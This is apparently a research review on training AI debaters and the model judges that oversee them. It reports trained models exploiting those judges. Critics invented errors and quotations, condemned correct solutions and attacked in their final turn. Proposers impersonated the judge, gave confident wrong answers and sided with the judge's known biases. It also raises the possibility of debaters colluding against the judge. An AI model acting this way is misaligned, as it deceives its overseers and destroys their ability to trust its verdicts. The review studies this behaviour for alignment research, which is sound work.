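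### What model judges get wrong

Judges' most familiar quirk is a preference for longer arguments. Khan and colleagues had to suppress it in 2024, and it was still there two years later, when Kenton and colleagues found that critics without a word limit wrote ever longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Optimisation doesn't always lead to longer answers, though. In Zhou's main experiment, the wrong answers that convinced the judge after training were shorter on average than the ones that had convinced it before, while the Gemma runs that exploited the judge produced longer answers.

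A debater's position also affects the verdict, and when debaters take turns, this effect is hard to separate from that of having the last word. Carro and colleagues ran 290 turn-taking debates for each pair of models. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. Khan and colleagues showed the judge both orders, but that isn't possible when each speech replies to the one before. It's also unclear how much of the second speaker's advantage comes from judge error. The second speaker has read its opponent's argument before writing, so its speech may be better, and the questions had no correct answers to check the verdicts against.

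Tone is harder to measure because it is difficult to separate from the rest of what a debater writes. Most of the evidence comes from reading trained models' outputs. For example, after Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic started using bold type, capital letters and invented quotations, and the judge often accepted the critic's claims.

Judges also tend to believe a speaker when nobody disagrees. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model judge in an earlier consultancy experiment sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. That judge was perhaps too easy to persuade, but the follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a judge trained to be better calibrated and still found no positive relationship between optimising consultants and judge accuracy.

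A more basic weakness is that seeing a finished solution can lead the judge to accept errors it is able to catch. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge solved 93% of the GSM8K problems on its own. Yet it accepted 72% of the trained proposer's wrong answers, even when Zhou instructed it to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, with the proposer's solution still in view, it accepted only 1.2%. Both acceptance rates come from 128 test questions.

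Having the judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming tasks, it helped an 8B judge but made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. Debate is supposed to help with problems the judge can't solve, where it has no good answer of its own to rely on.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

A debater can also use the judge's existing opinions. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral and contested questions, the judge picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's own views played a large part in this, though one side may have had better arguments each time. If they are right, a debater that can choose its side can gain more by picking the one the judge already favours than by arguing well.

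To see whether models would do this, Carro and colleagues described the judge's character to each model before the debate and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description to clash with the view the model had already given. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a judge described as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice.

When the models were given a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view for the one that judge would favour, but they rarely did so without a description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debate. Nobody had optimised these models to win debates, so they already tended to suit the judge before any debate training.

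The study can't show that switching helps debaters win, because only the debaters saw the descriptions, and the actual judge was instructed to be objective. Switching probably lost them some debates, since they were less persuasive when arguing against their own views. With a real judge who had strong opinions, it might win them more debates than it lost.

In proposer-critic debate, the proposer chooses which answer to defend, so it can win by stating a common misconception that the judge shares. The critic then has to change the judge's mind instead of just pointing out a mistake. Debaters can't choose their answers this way in assigned-answer debate, because the experimenter chooses the sides.

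### Small models trained against frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how far proposers exploit judges when there is no critic. The proposers were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained to write solutions on 2,000 GSM8K examples. The eight judges came from four model series and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 of the possible pairings and ran each with two to four random seeds.

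The judge read a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on how much more probable "yes" was than "no". Wang used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more probable. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps.

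The table shows seven of the pairings and the two control runs, which rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy and acceptance were both measured on the same 200 test problems, which the proposers never trained on.

| Judge | Proposer | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge's acceptance, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
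| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| True labels | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
| True labels | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points during training in any of the 12 pairings, and with 200 problems a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. Accuracy therefore never clearly improved, whereas in the usual overoptimisation curve true quality improves before it declines.

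The control makes this result harder to interpret for the smaller proposer. On a larger test of 500 problems, training on true labels raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge prevented a gain for this model. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points from true labels, with an interval that includes zero. It may have been unable to learn much from so short a run, whatever the source of the labels. But the training recipe can't explain the 0.5B model's losses, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% with true labels and fell to 9% with the Qwen 1.5B judge and 2% with the smallest OLMo judge.

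Judged only by the solutions written during training, the models improved in 11 of the 12 pairings, with the share of correct solutions rising in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang traced most of this, in the four pairings checked, to the models answering more consistently. During training, a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, whereas in the main tests it always took the most probable one. The randomly sampled solutions became more like those produced by always taking the most probable token, but the latter hardly improved. With the 1.5B proposer and the Qwen 3B judge, accuracy rose by 23 points for sampled solutions and by 3.5 points, which isn't statistically significant, for solutions made from the most probable tokens. Runs with true labels showed the same early effect, so it isn't a sign of exploitation, but it could hide one.

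The wrong solutions that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. One problem in the training set says that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and asks for the total. The 1.5B proposer correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then gave the total as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when it is 41. The Qwen 7B judge, the best one in the study, accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

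The solution contains no attempt to manipulate the judge. Its layout is neat and every step except the last is right. The judge had to give its verdict as a single token, without writing out any working, so it had little opportunity to redo the addition. Debate should expose this kind of error most easily, because a critic only has to write that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, which even a weak judge can check.

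Most of the errors were less obvious than this one. Of 220 accepted wrong solutions sorted by their first mistake, 127 had a wrong plan (such as a missing step or the wrong operation), 54 had an arithmetic error and 28 were based on a misreading of the problem. In most pairings, the accepted wrong solutions were shorter than the rejected ones. The models wrote solutions of this kind before training, and the judges accepted some of them. Training made these solutions more common and more likely to be accepted, but did not produce a new way of fooling the judge.

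### Does a better judge help, or a bigger lead over the proposer?

Kenton and colleagues describe exploitation as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. That suggests that how quickly the judge fails depends on the gap between the two, though it may depend only on the judge's own quality. Developers would plan differently in the two cases, because a judge's lead over the model shrinks as the model improves, even though the judge's own quality stays the same.

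Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one before training starts. The gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus the log-odds of the proposer's accuracy. For the Qwen 3B judge and the 0.5B proposer this gives

$$\ln\frac{0.844}{0.156} - \ln\frac{0.33}{0.67} \approx 2.4,$$

and for the 7B judge and the 1.5B proposer it gives about 1.5. So the 3B judge was further ahead of its proposer, although the 7B judge was better. If the gap set the pace, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long.

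The 3B judge failed much sooner than the 7B judge. Wang recorded when each judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%, which took about 26 steps for the 3B judge and about 90 for the 7B judge. A second comparison, also chosen in advance, showed the same pattern, with the pair with the larger gap taking about 19 steps and the other about 37.

Better judges also tended to be fooled less deeply in the end. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between this depth and the judge's AUC was −0.69, against −0.30 for the gap, and only the first was distinguishable from zero. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings that share judges and proposers are too few to separate the two explanations. AUC also doesn't fully account for how deeply a judge was fooled. With the 0.5B proposer, the OLMo 7B judge was fooled clearly more than the Llama 8B judge, although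 the two had nearly the same AUC at the start.

These results count against the idea that a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the proposer. Even the best judge, Qwen 7B, gave limited protection. At the start of training it accepted 16% of the smaller proposer's wrong solutions and 22% of the larger one's, and by the end it accepted about half of both. The results offer little evidence about judges much less capable than the proposer, which is the case debate was designed for, because the only judge smaller than its proposer solved about as many problems.

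The study as a whole warrants some caution because it is a single-author preprint on one set of easy problems, and an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments and drafted the text under Wang's direction. However, Wang specified most of the comparisons in writing before the runs and lists the departures from that plan. The central pattern also agrees with Zhou's, although the two studies used different training methods and mostly different models.

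### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Adding a critic should help the judge catch mistakes like 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. But the critic wins when the judge rejects the solution, so it can also benefit when the judge rejects a correct one.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. Kenton and colleagues discuss this experiment as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model than Wang's, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter debate, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer could answer the critique before the critic gave a final reply. For comparison, they trained one proposer with no critic and another on true labels.

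In the longer debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or inadequate whether or not anything was wrong. It had also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge mostly sided with the critic. When the debaters' own model served as judge, the same thing happened more slowly and less severely.

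So the critic had combined two of the quirks described above, the effects of tone and of having the last word. Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the models, because the rules gave the critic no reward for honesty and always gave it the final turn.

The proposer's accuracy still rose. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced accuracy between that of the proposer trained without a critic and that of the one trained on true labels. With the stronger judge, the conditions were hard to tell apart.

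This evidence is encouraging but thin. Each condition had only one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of these problems, and they suspect that Wells and colleagues limited each response to 768 tokens to leave the model room to improve. Some of the gain might then come from learning to fit a solution into the limit.

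### How a proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse

A proposer can learn even from a judge who rejects nearly everything, as long as right solutions score higher than wrong ones on average. The reason lies in how the training algorithm uses the rewards. Like Wang, Wells and colleagues had the proposer write eight solutions to each problem and compared them only with each other. If solution $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the group's average is $\bar r$, its advantage is

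$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Training makes a solution more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. If a critic lowers every reward in the group by the same amount, the average falls by that amount too, so the advantages don't change.

Suppose four of the eight solutions are right and four are wrong. The table gives the judge's chance of accepting each kind with each of three invented critics.

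| Critic | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Average | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Harsh | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Harsh, and most effective against right solutions | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | −0.025 | +0.025 |

When the harsh critic replaces the mild one, judge accuracy falls from 70% to 57.5%, and the share of correct solutions the judge rejects rises from one fifth to four fifths. The judge is then nearly useless for deciding whether a solution is correct, but correct solutions keep a positive advantage, so the proposer still learns to favour them.

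The harsh critic slows learning because it makes the advantages smaller. The actual rewards are also noisier than these averages. If the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each solution, it rejects all eight about a third of the time under the harsh critic, and the proposer then learns nothing from that problem. Under the mild critic, all eight verdicts agree only about 1% of the time.

The third critic's rhetoric works best against correct solutions, perhaps because they are shorter and easier to call incomplete, so the proposer learns to give wrong answers. Some versions of the algorithm, including Wang's, also divide each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. With the averages in the table, this would make the advantages in all three rows exactly 1 and −1. That would restore the signal to full strength under the harsh critic, but the push towards wrong answers under the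 third critic would be just as strong.

Comparing solutions within a group gives no such protection against the proposer's own tricks. Suppose a right solution has a 0.5 chance of acceptance and a wrong one 0.2, and a confident opening adds 0.4 to either. A wrong solution with the opening then scores 0.6 and beats a right solution without it, so training reinforces both the opening and the error. Once every solution uses the opening, right ones lead again, by 0.9 to 0.6. But if the trick is strong enough to bring every solution's chance close to 1, as in Zhou's experiment, the difference between right and wrong solutions is too small to teach the proposer much. This may be why a proposer can keep improving against a critic that exploits the judge, while Wang's proposers, which exploited the judge themselves, stopped improving or got worse.

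### If only the proposals matter

Wells and colleagues suggest that this kind of exploitation by the critic might be acceptable if training improves the solutions and developers use only those solutions afterwards, because the critic's bluster would then be an unwanted but harmless by-product.

Kenton and colleagues provide some further support for this. In one of their runs with a weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead the judge. Later in training, the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge accepted its critiques, yet the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy as against an ordinary critic.

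However, the defence works only while right solutions keep scoring above wrong ones, and a developer without an answer key can't easily tell whether they do. In the example above, the proposer's win rate drops from 60% to 12.5% under the harsh critic and to 7.5% under the critic that teaches it to be wrong. Both drops look like the result of a stricter judge. Running the same debate on problems with known answers would reveal the difference for those problems. It is much less certain whether better solutions would also keep scoring higher on tasks such as research proposals, where a critic can nearly always argue that "this is incomplete".

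Wells and colleagues had no comparable run with a critic that stayed honest, so the rise in accuracy with a dishonest critic doesn't show that the dishonesty did no harm. Their proposer remained below the one trained on true labels, and lost signal of the kind in the example could be part of the reason.

Discarding the critic also means discarding the verdicts. If someone later used the trained debaters to check a doubtful answer in front of the judge, the judge would reject good answers along with bad ones.

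Not running the critic does not necessarily get rid of it, because the same model may have been trained in both roles. Kenton and colleagues used a single set of weights for both, and Wells and colleagues also trained by self-play. The model that writes the solutions has then also practised, over many training steps, raising false objections and agreeing with someone before turning on them. Neither group measured whether these behaviours appear when the model does other tasks.

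## The case that the rules of the debate decide the outcome

Optimising debaters made the judge more accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiments but much less accurate in those of Wells and colleagues. One possible explanation is that whether truth or exploitation wins depends on rules such as who speaks last and how much each player may write, and on whether those rules leave the players evenly matched. The proposer learns nothing from a critic that wins every debate, because right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and a critic that never wins has no effect.

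The main evidence is an experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. Their judge's verdicts stayed reliable when they trained the proposer against a critic and deteriorated when they trained it alone. But they got this result only after limiting the length of the critiques.

### Training with and without a critic

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. Eight votes from a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determined how the reward was divided between the two roles. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of the problems and measured the main results on the other half.

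Each player reasoned privately before writing the text that the other player and the judge would read. The judge voted only on whether the proposer's final answer was right.

Finding a flaw in the reasoning therefore didn't settle the verdict, and a careful judge might have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces debate's theoretical appeal, which is that the judge only has to check one disputed step.

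The main debates consisted of a solution and one critique. For each problem, the training code picked one of these two turns at random, sampled several versions of it and ran the debate to a verdict from each one. It updated the weights only on the chosen turn, so about half of each batch trained the proposer and half trained the critic. For comparison, the researchers also trained proposers without a critic. The baseline trained them on the judge's votes, and another run trained them on correct answers.

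Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
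| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With training on correct answers as the upper limit, debate covered this share of the distance from the baseline:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays at its peak is more useful than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

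### How certain is the higher peak?

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats the model's repeated answers to each problem as independent, although answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Based on the published figures, the difference is about three standard errors. If the correlation cuts the effective number of answers to a quarter, the standard error doubles and the probability falls to about 93%.

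The calculation also ignores differences between training runs. The baseline figure pools three runs with different random seeds. The debate figure pools four runs with different rules: three with word limits of 50, 100 and 150, and one with another prompt for the critic. Pooling them is defensible, since Kenton and colleagues checked that runs with different word limits behaved alike, but the calculation still compares four runs with three. The upper limit comes from a single run. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, debate would have recovered 23% of the gap instead of 45%.

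The way the researchers chose the peaks probably favours debate too. They picked each run's best stretch on the validation problems and then reported accuracy on that same stretch, so lucky measurements can raise the reported peak. An accuracy curve that stays level gives more chances for this than one that rises and falls, because more of its measurements are near the top. Judging from the intervals, each debate run's peak rests on very roughly 1,600 answers, which means a standard error of about one point. Luck could therefore account for a good part of a two-point difference, but not for the baseline's long decline, which doesn't depend on the choice of any one step.

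### What the players learned to write

The prompts call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to add remarks approving its own solution, written as if by the judge or the absent Bob. About 90% of its solutions included such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The prompts may have suggested the impersonation, since the only solution prompt that Kenton and colleagues print includes a warning to the proposer that Bob will look for errors, and the baseline judge's prompt also mentions him.

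In one of the published examples, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for the remaining typing. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. Under that assumption, the order depends only on which of the first seven letters are still in the pile, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities.

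But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it when the secretary has already typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can fall in any of $k+1$ places or be absent, so the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The proposer's solution repeats its argument many times, partly in other voices, and adds that "Bob can't find flaws". The judge follows the same steps and accepts the solution.

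During the baseline run, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its checks became superficial, even though its weights never changed. The proposer had apparently found a style of solution that led the judge to check less.

In the debates, the proposer didn't pick up most of these habits, although it still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned two main approaches. One was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones, which could win it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later.

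Kenton and colleagues present two transcripts as representative, one in which the critic persuades the judge and one in which it fails. In the first, the proposer minimised an expression by using a value that no three real numbers could produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge checked the point at length and agreed. In the second, the proposer had correctly found two solutions to a problem about a geometric sequence, but the critic called its handling of a special case contradictory. The judge worked through the case and dismissed the objection. The paper doesn't report how often false objections like this one persuaded the judge.

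The players' learning also slowed on its own. In matches between players from slightly different stages of training, the proposer kept improving for about the first 40% of the run and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither clearly gained on the other, and they showed no sign of cycling through strategies that beat each other in turn. The flat reward late in training therefore seems to reflect two players who had mostly stopped changing.

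### The critic's advantage and the word limit

Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that the critic has a structural advantage. It reads the solution before it writes and can target whatever looks weakest, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. In the preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic came to win almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

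An invented example shows how a dominant critic can erase the reward for being right. Suppose the judge's log-odds of accepting a solution start at 2. If the solution contains a real flaw, the critic's explanation of it lowers them by 3. Verbose bluster lowers them by a further $b$, whether or not there is a flaw. Then

$$P(\text{accept a right solution}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-b)}}, \qquad P(\text{accept a wrong one}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-b-3)}}.$$

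With a little bluster, $b = 1$, the judge accepts 73% of right solutions and 12% of wrong ones, so the proposer has a strong reason to be right. With $b = 6$, the judge accepts 1.8% of right solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones. About 86% of right solutions would then lose all eight votes, and the proposer would earn as much for them as for wrong ones.

However, a missing signal should make accuracy stall, and in the preliminary runs it collapsed. Perhaps the remaining reward favoured something other than correctness. Training the critic may also have damaged the model's ability to solve problems, since both roles share the same weights. Kenton and colleagues mention such interference as a possible drawback of their design, but they published no analysis of those runs that would distinguish between these explanations.

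Their remedy was to cap the critic's visible text at 50, 100 or 150 words, using an instruction and a penalty that grew with the excess. They did not cap the critic's private reasoning or the proposer's solution. Accuracy and training dynamics were similar at all three limits, so the exact number seems to matter little within this range. But at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Nobody has reported where between 150 words and no limit the collapse begins.

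A word limit restricts honest critics as well as dishonest ones. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a judge that is weaker than both players, and a critic that can't explain such an error may do better with a short bluff. This drawback may not show up on the competition problems, because a wrong solution often has one faulty step that a critic can name in a sentence. On a long research plan or a large piece of code, the limit could prevent the critic from making the objection that matters.

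The limit also deals with only one of the judge's quirks. Even with it, the critic sometimes wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic" flaws. In the post, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they admit that the trained critic fell short of this. In their view, the critic's lies don't count against the protocol, because they would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They worry that restraining the critic's tricks also restrains its real objections.

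Despite their positive result, they think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless designers restrict the players. This agrees with the pessimistic view of what happens when developers simply set two models against each other, and it makes the optimistic result depend on finding the right restrictions. Kenton and colleagues could tell when a set of rules had failed because they had an answer key, which developers would lack on the tasks that debate is meant for.

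### A weaker judge and the right to reply

If the rules matter, better rules might make up for a worse judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. They then compared three games: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

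The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal, less well with the critique alone, and worst with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Proposers trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal were nearly as accurate as those trained with the full-strength judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary runs with the full-strength judge found no benefit from adding a rebuttal, apparently because that judge's verdicts were already holding up.

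With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the full-strength judge's did without one, but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This is plausible because a proposer can learn from an inaccurate judge until the judge's errors grow enough that wrong solutions score higher than correct ones.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. Without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed the weakened judge. It invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and most of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. With a rebuttal, the proposer blustered too, using bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Yet the judge's short verdicts discussed the mathematics more than they had without a rebuttal. Perhaps the two players' bluster partly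 cancelled out, just as a quirk cancels out in Khan and colleagues' tournament arithmetic when it helps both sides equally.

The published example is mild. The proposer correctly solved a problem about two numbers with $x^y = y^x$. The critic urged the judge to look hard at one derivative but made no actual objection. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard, and the judge accepted the solution, though it isn't clear that the judge needed the reply to do so.

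Rebuttals made no such difference when Elasky and colleagues tested models without training them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and later exchanges neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. A post about that study, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), warns against concluding that rebuttals are useless in training. The two results may be compatible, because a critic not trained to win probably invents fewer quotations, so a rebuttal has less to correct. The post also advises researchers to check whether the judge verifies a critique or simply treats it as testimony. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge often seems to have treated it as testimony.

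A rebuttal both adds a reply and gives the proposer the last word, so the experiment can't show which rule change helped. In Wells and colleagues' longer debate, the critic spoke last and the verdicts got worse. This suggests that the order matters, but the two experiments also differ in their models, problems and length limits.

The same experiment shows that the outcome also depends on the judge. When the debate consisted of a solution and one critique, the weakened judge's verdicts were much less robust than the full-strength judge's. Rules that balance the players with one judge may therefore strongly favour the critic with another.

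### When the instructions conflict with the reward

Changing the players' instructions affected their behaviour much less than changing their reward. The default prompt described the critic as an honest broker whose main duty was to the truth. Another prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Kenton and colleagues found that training produced the same adversarial nitpicking under both prompts, because the reward was the same.

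In a harder test, the prompt told the proposer to solve the problem privately and then hide an error in its written solution, so that the final answer would be wrong. The proposer's accuracy began far below normal. At first it made unexplained leaps to its answers, and it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it began to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt.

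The recovery happened with and without a critic, so debate didn't cause it. It shows that the judge's approval rewarded correct answers strongly enough to override a prompt. After the recovery, though, the proposer that faced a critic kept its accuracy better with the full-strength judge than the one that didn't, much as in the main experiment.

With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer with the misleading prompt exploited the judge more slowly than the one with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues think it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt. By then its rewards were high, so it had less to gain from exploitation. Exploitation can therefore come later simply because the model has something else to learn first.

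The reward overrode the instruction to give wrong answers because wrong answers lost. It didn't stop the critic that was told to mislead the weakened judge from inventing errors, presumably because those errors won votes.

Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. A model that gives wrong answers because its prompt says so can drop the behaviour as soon as it is no longer rewarded. A model that had learned to deceive its supervisors during earlier training might continue to do so, and might behave well only while the judge was watching. In the post, Kenton and colleagues note that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Their approach assumes that training starts before the models are inclined to collude.

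### Two remedies without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways to protect the judge by changing what it sees, without adding a critic, and both did worse than the ordinary baseline.

In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. The hope was that a correct solution beside a wrong one would expose the error. Instead, the proposer exploited the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions singly. One likely reason is that a comparison always rewards one solution, even when both are wrong. If a proposer is right 70% of the time and its two attempts were independent, both would be right or both wrong in

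$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$$

of pairs. The real share is probably higher, since the difficulty of a problem affects both attempts. In all of those pairs correctness can't decide the winner, and the reward goes to whatever else the judge prefers. The comparison was a preliminary one, which measured results on the full set of problems instead of a separate validation half.

In the second, the proposer had to write its solution as numbered, length-limited steps so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that keeping to the format used up effort that the model needed for the mathematics. Limiting the critic's length helped, but limiting the length of the proposer's steps did not, which suggests that the benefit comes from the balance between the players rather than from brevity itself.

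Having an opponent wasn't enough either. In preliminary runs, debates did no better than the baseline when they allowed a draw or when the critic didn't train alongside the proposer. These failures support the view that details of the game matter, but they also raise the possibility that the successful version is one of several the researchers tried. The researchers say that balancing the game took some care and iteration.

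### Less exploitation, or just slower learning?

The main comparison has a weakness that affects all of these conclusions about debate and the baseline. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower in debate, because training with two players was otherwise unstable. Also, only half of each debate batch trained the proposer's solutions. They give both differences as reasons why debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy, but these could also explain why the proposer took longer to exploit the judge.

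Such settings can matter a great deal. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems in which the models could cheat the tests. They measured the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were cheating. With the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem or the order of the problems moved that step substantially. A better order for the same problems let them train almost twice as long before cheating took over. These experiments had no model judge and no debate, but they show that changing the training settings can delay exploitation without a better reward.

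Deng and colleagues also give reason to distrust small numbers of runs. When they used five runs to predict the median onset in five more runs with identical settings, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. Kenton and colleagues had only three baseline runs and four debate runs.

A fairer comparison would match runs by how strongly training had optimised the model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between a stand-in reward and true quality grows fairly predictably with the strength of optimisation. Kenton and colleagues compare runs by training step, but one step of debate may change the proposer much less than one step of the baseline.

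A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the change per step is proportional to the learning rate and to the proposer's share of the batch, a debate step moves the proposer

$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{8}$$

as far as a baseline step. After a whole debate run, the proposer would have moved only as far as the baseline proposer had after 12.5% of a run of the same length. The baseline's impersonations reached 90% of solutions at the 30% mark, so the debate proposer might simply never have got that far. One eighth is only an illustration, because many training algorithms rescale their updates and this one is proprietary.

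Slower learning alone doesn't explain the results well. If it did, debate would follow the same path as the baseline at a lower speed, reaching the same peak later and then declining. Accuracy in debate instead levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed level until the end. The baseline peaked quickly and then fell, so a slowed-down copy of it should probably have begun to fall by then too. Debate also reached a higher peak, but this is the less certain of the two findings because a lower learning rate can change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

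The obvious control is a proposer-only run slowed down to match debate, with the lower learning rate and half as many solutions in each batch. The paper's appendices cover the pooling of runs, a smaller training set, the single-player remedies and a critic trained with true answers, but they don't include this control. If such a baseline held its accuracy for as long as debate did, developers could get much of the stability without the extra complexity of training a critic. If its accuracy still declined after the same amount of learning, the case for debate would be much stronger.

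The same problem affects the benefit of the rebuttal, to a lesser degree. The training code picks each turn equally often, so adding a third turn cuts the opening solution's share of the batch from a half to a third, and the critic's share likewise. Both players would then learn to exploit the weakened judge somewhat more slowly, even if the rebuttal had no effect.

This objection applies less to the word limit. Critics with and without the limit play the same two-turn game, with the same division of the batch and, as far as the paper indicates, the same reduced learning rate. Slower learning therefore can't easily explain why accuracy held in one case and collapsed in the other. This is the most direct evidence that a single rule can decide the outcome, but it comes from preliminary runs for which Kenton and colleagues published no curves.

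## Does the gain hold when debaters are trained rather than selected?

The judge became more accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but they only selected arguments and did not train the debaters. The critic that learned to condemn every solution had trained against its judge for many steps. The gain in accuracy may therefore depend on keeping the optimisation weak, so it matters how well best-of-n selection predicts the effects of training.

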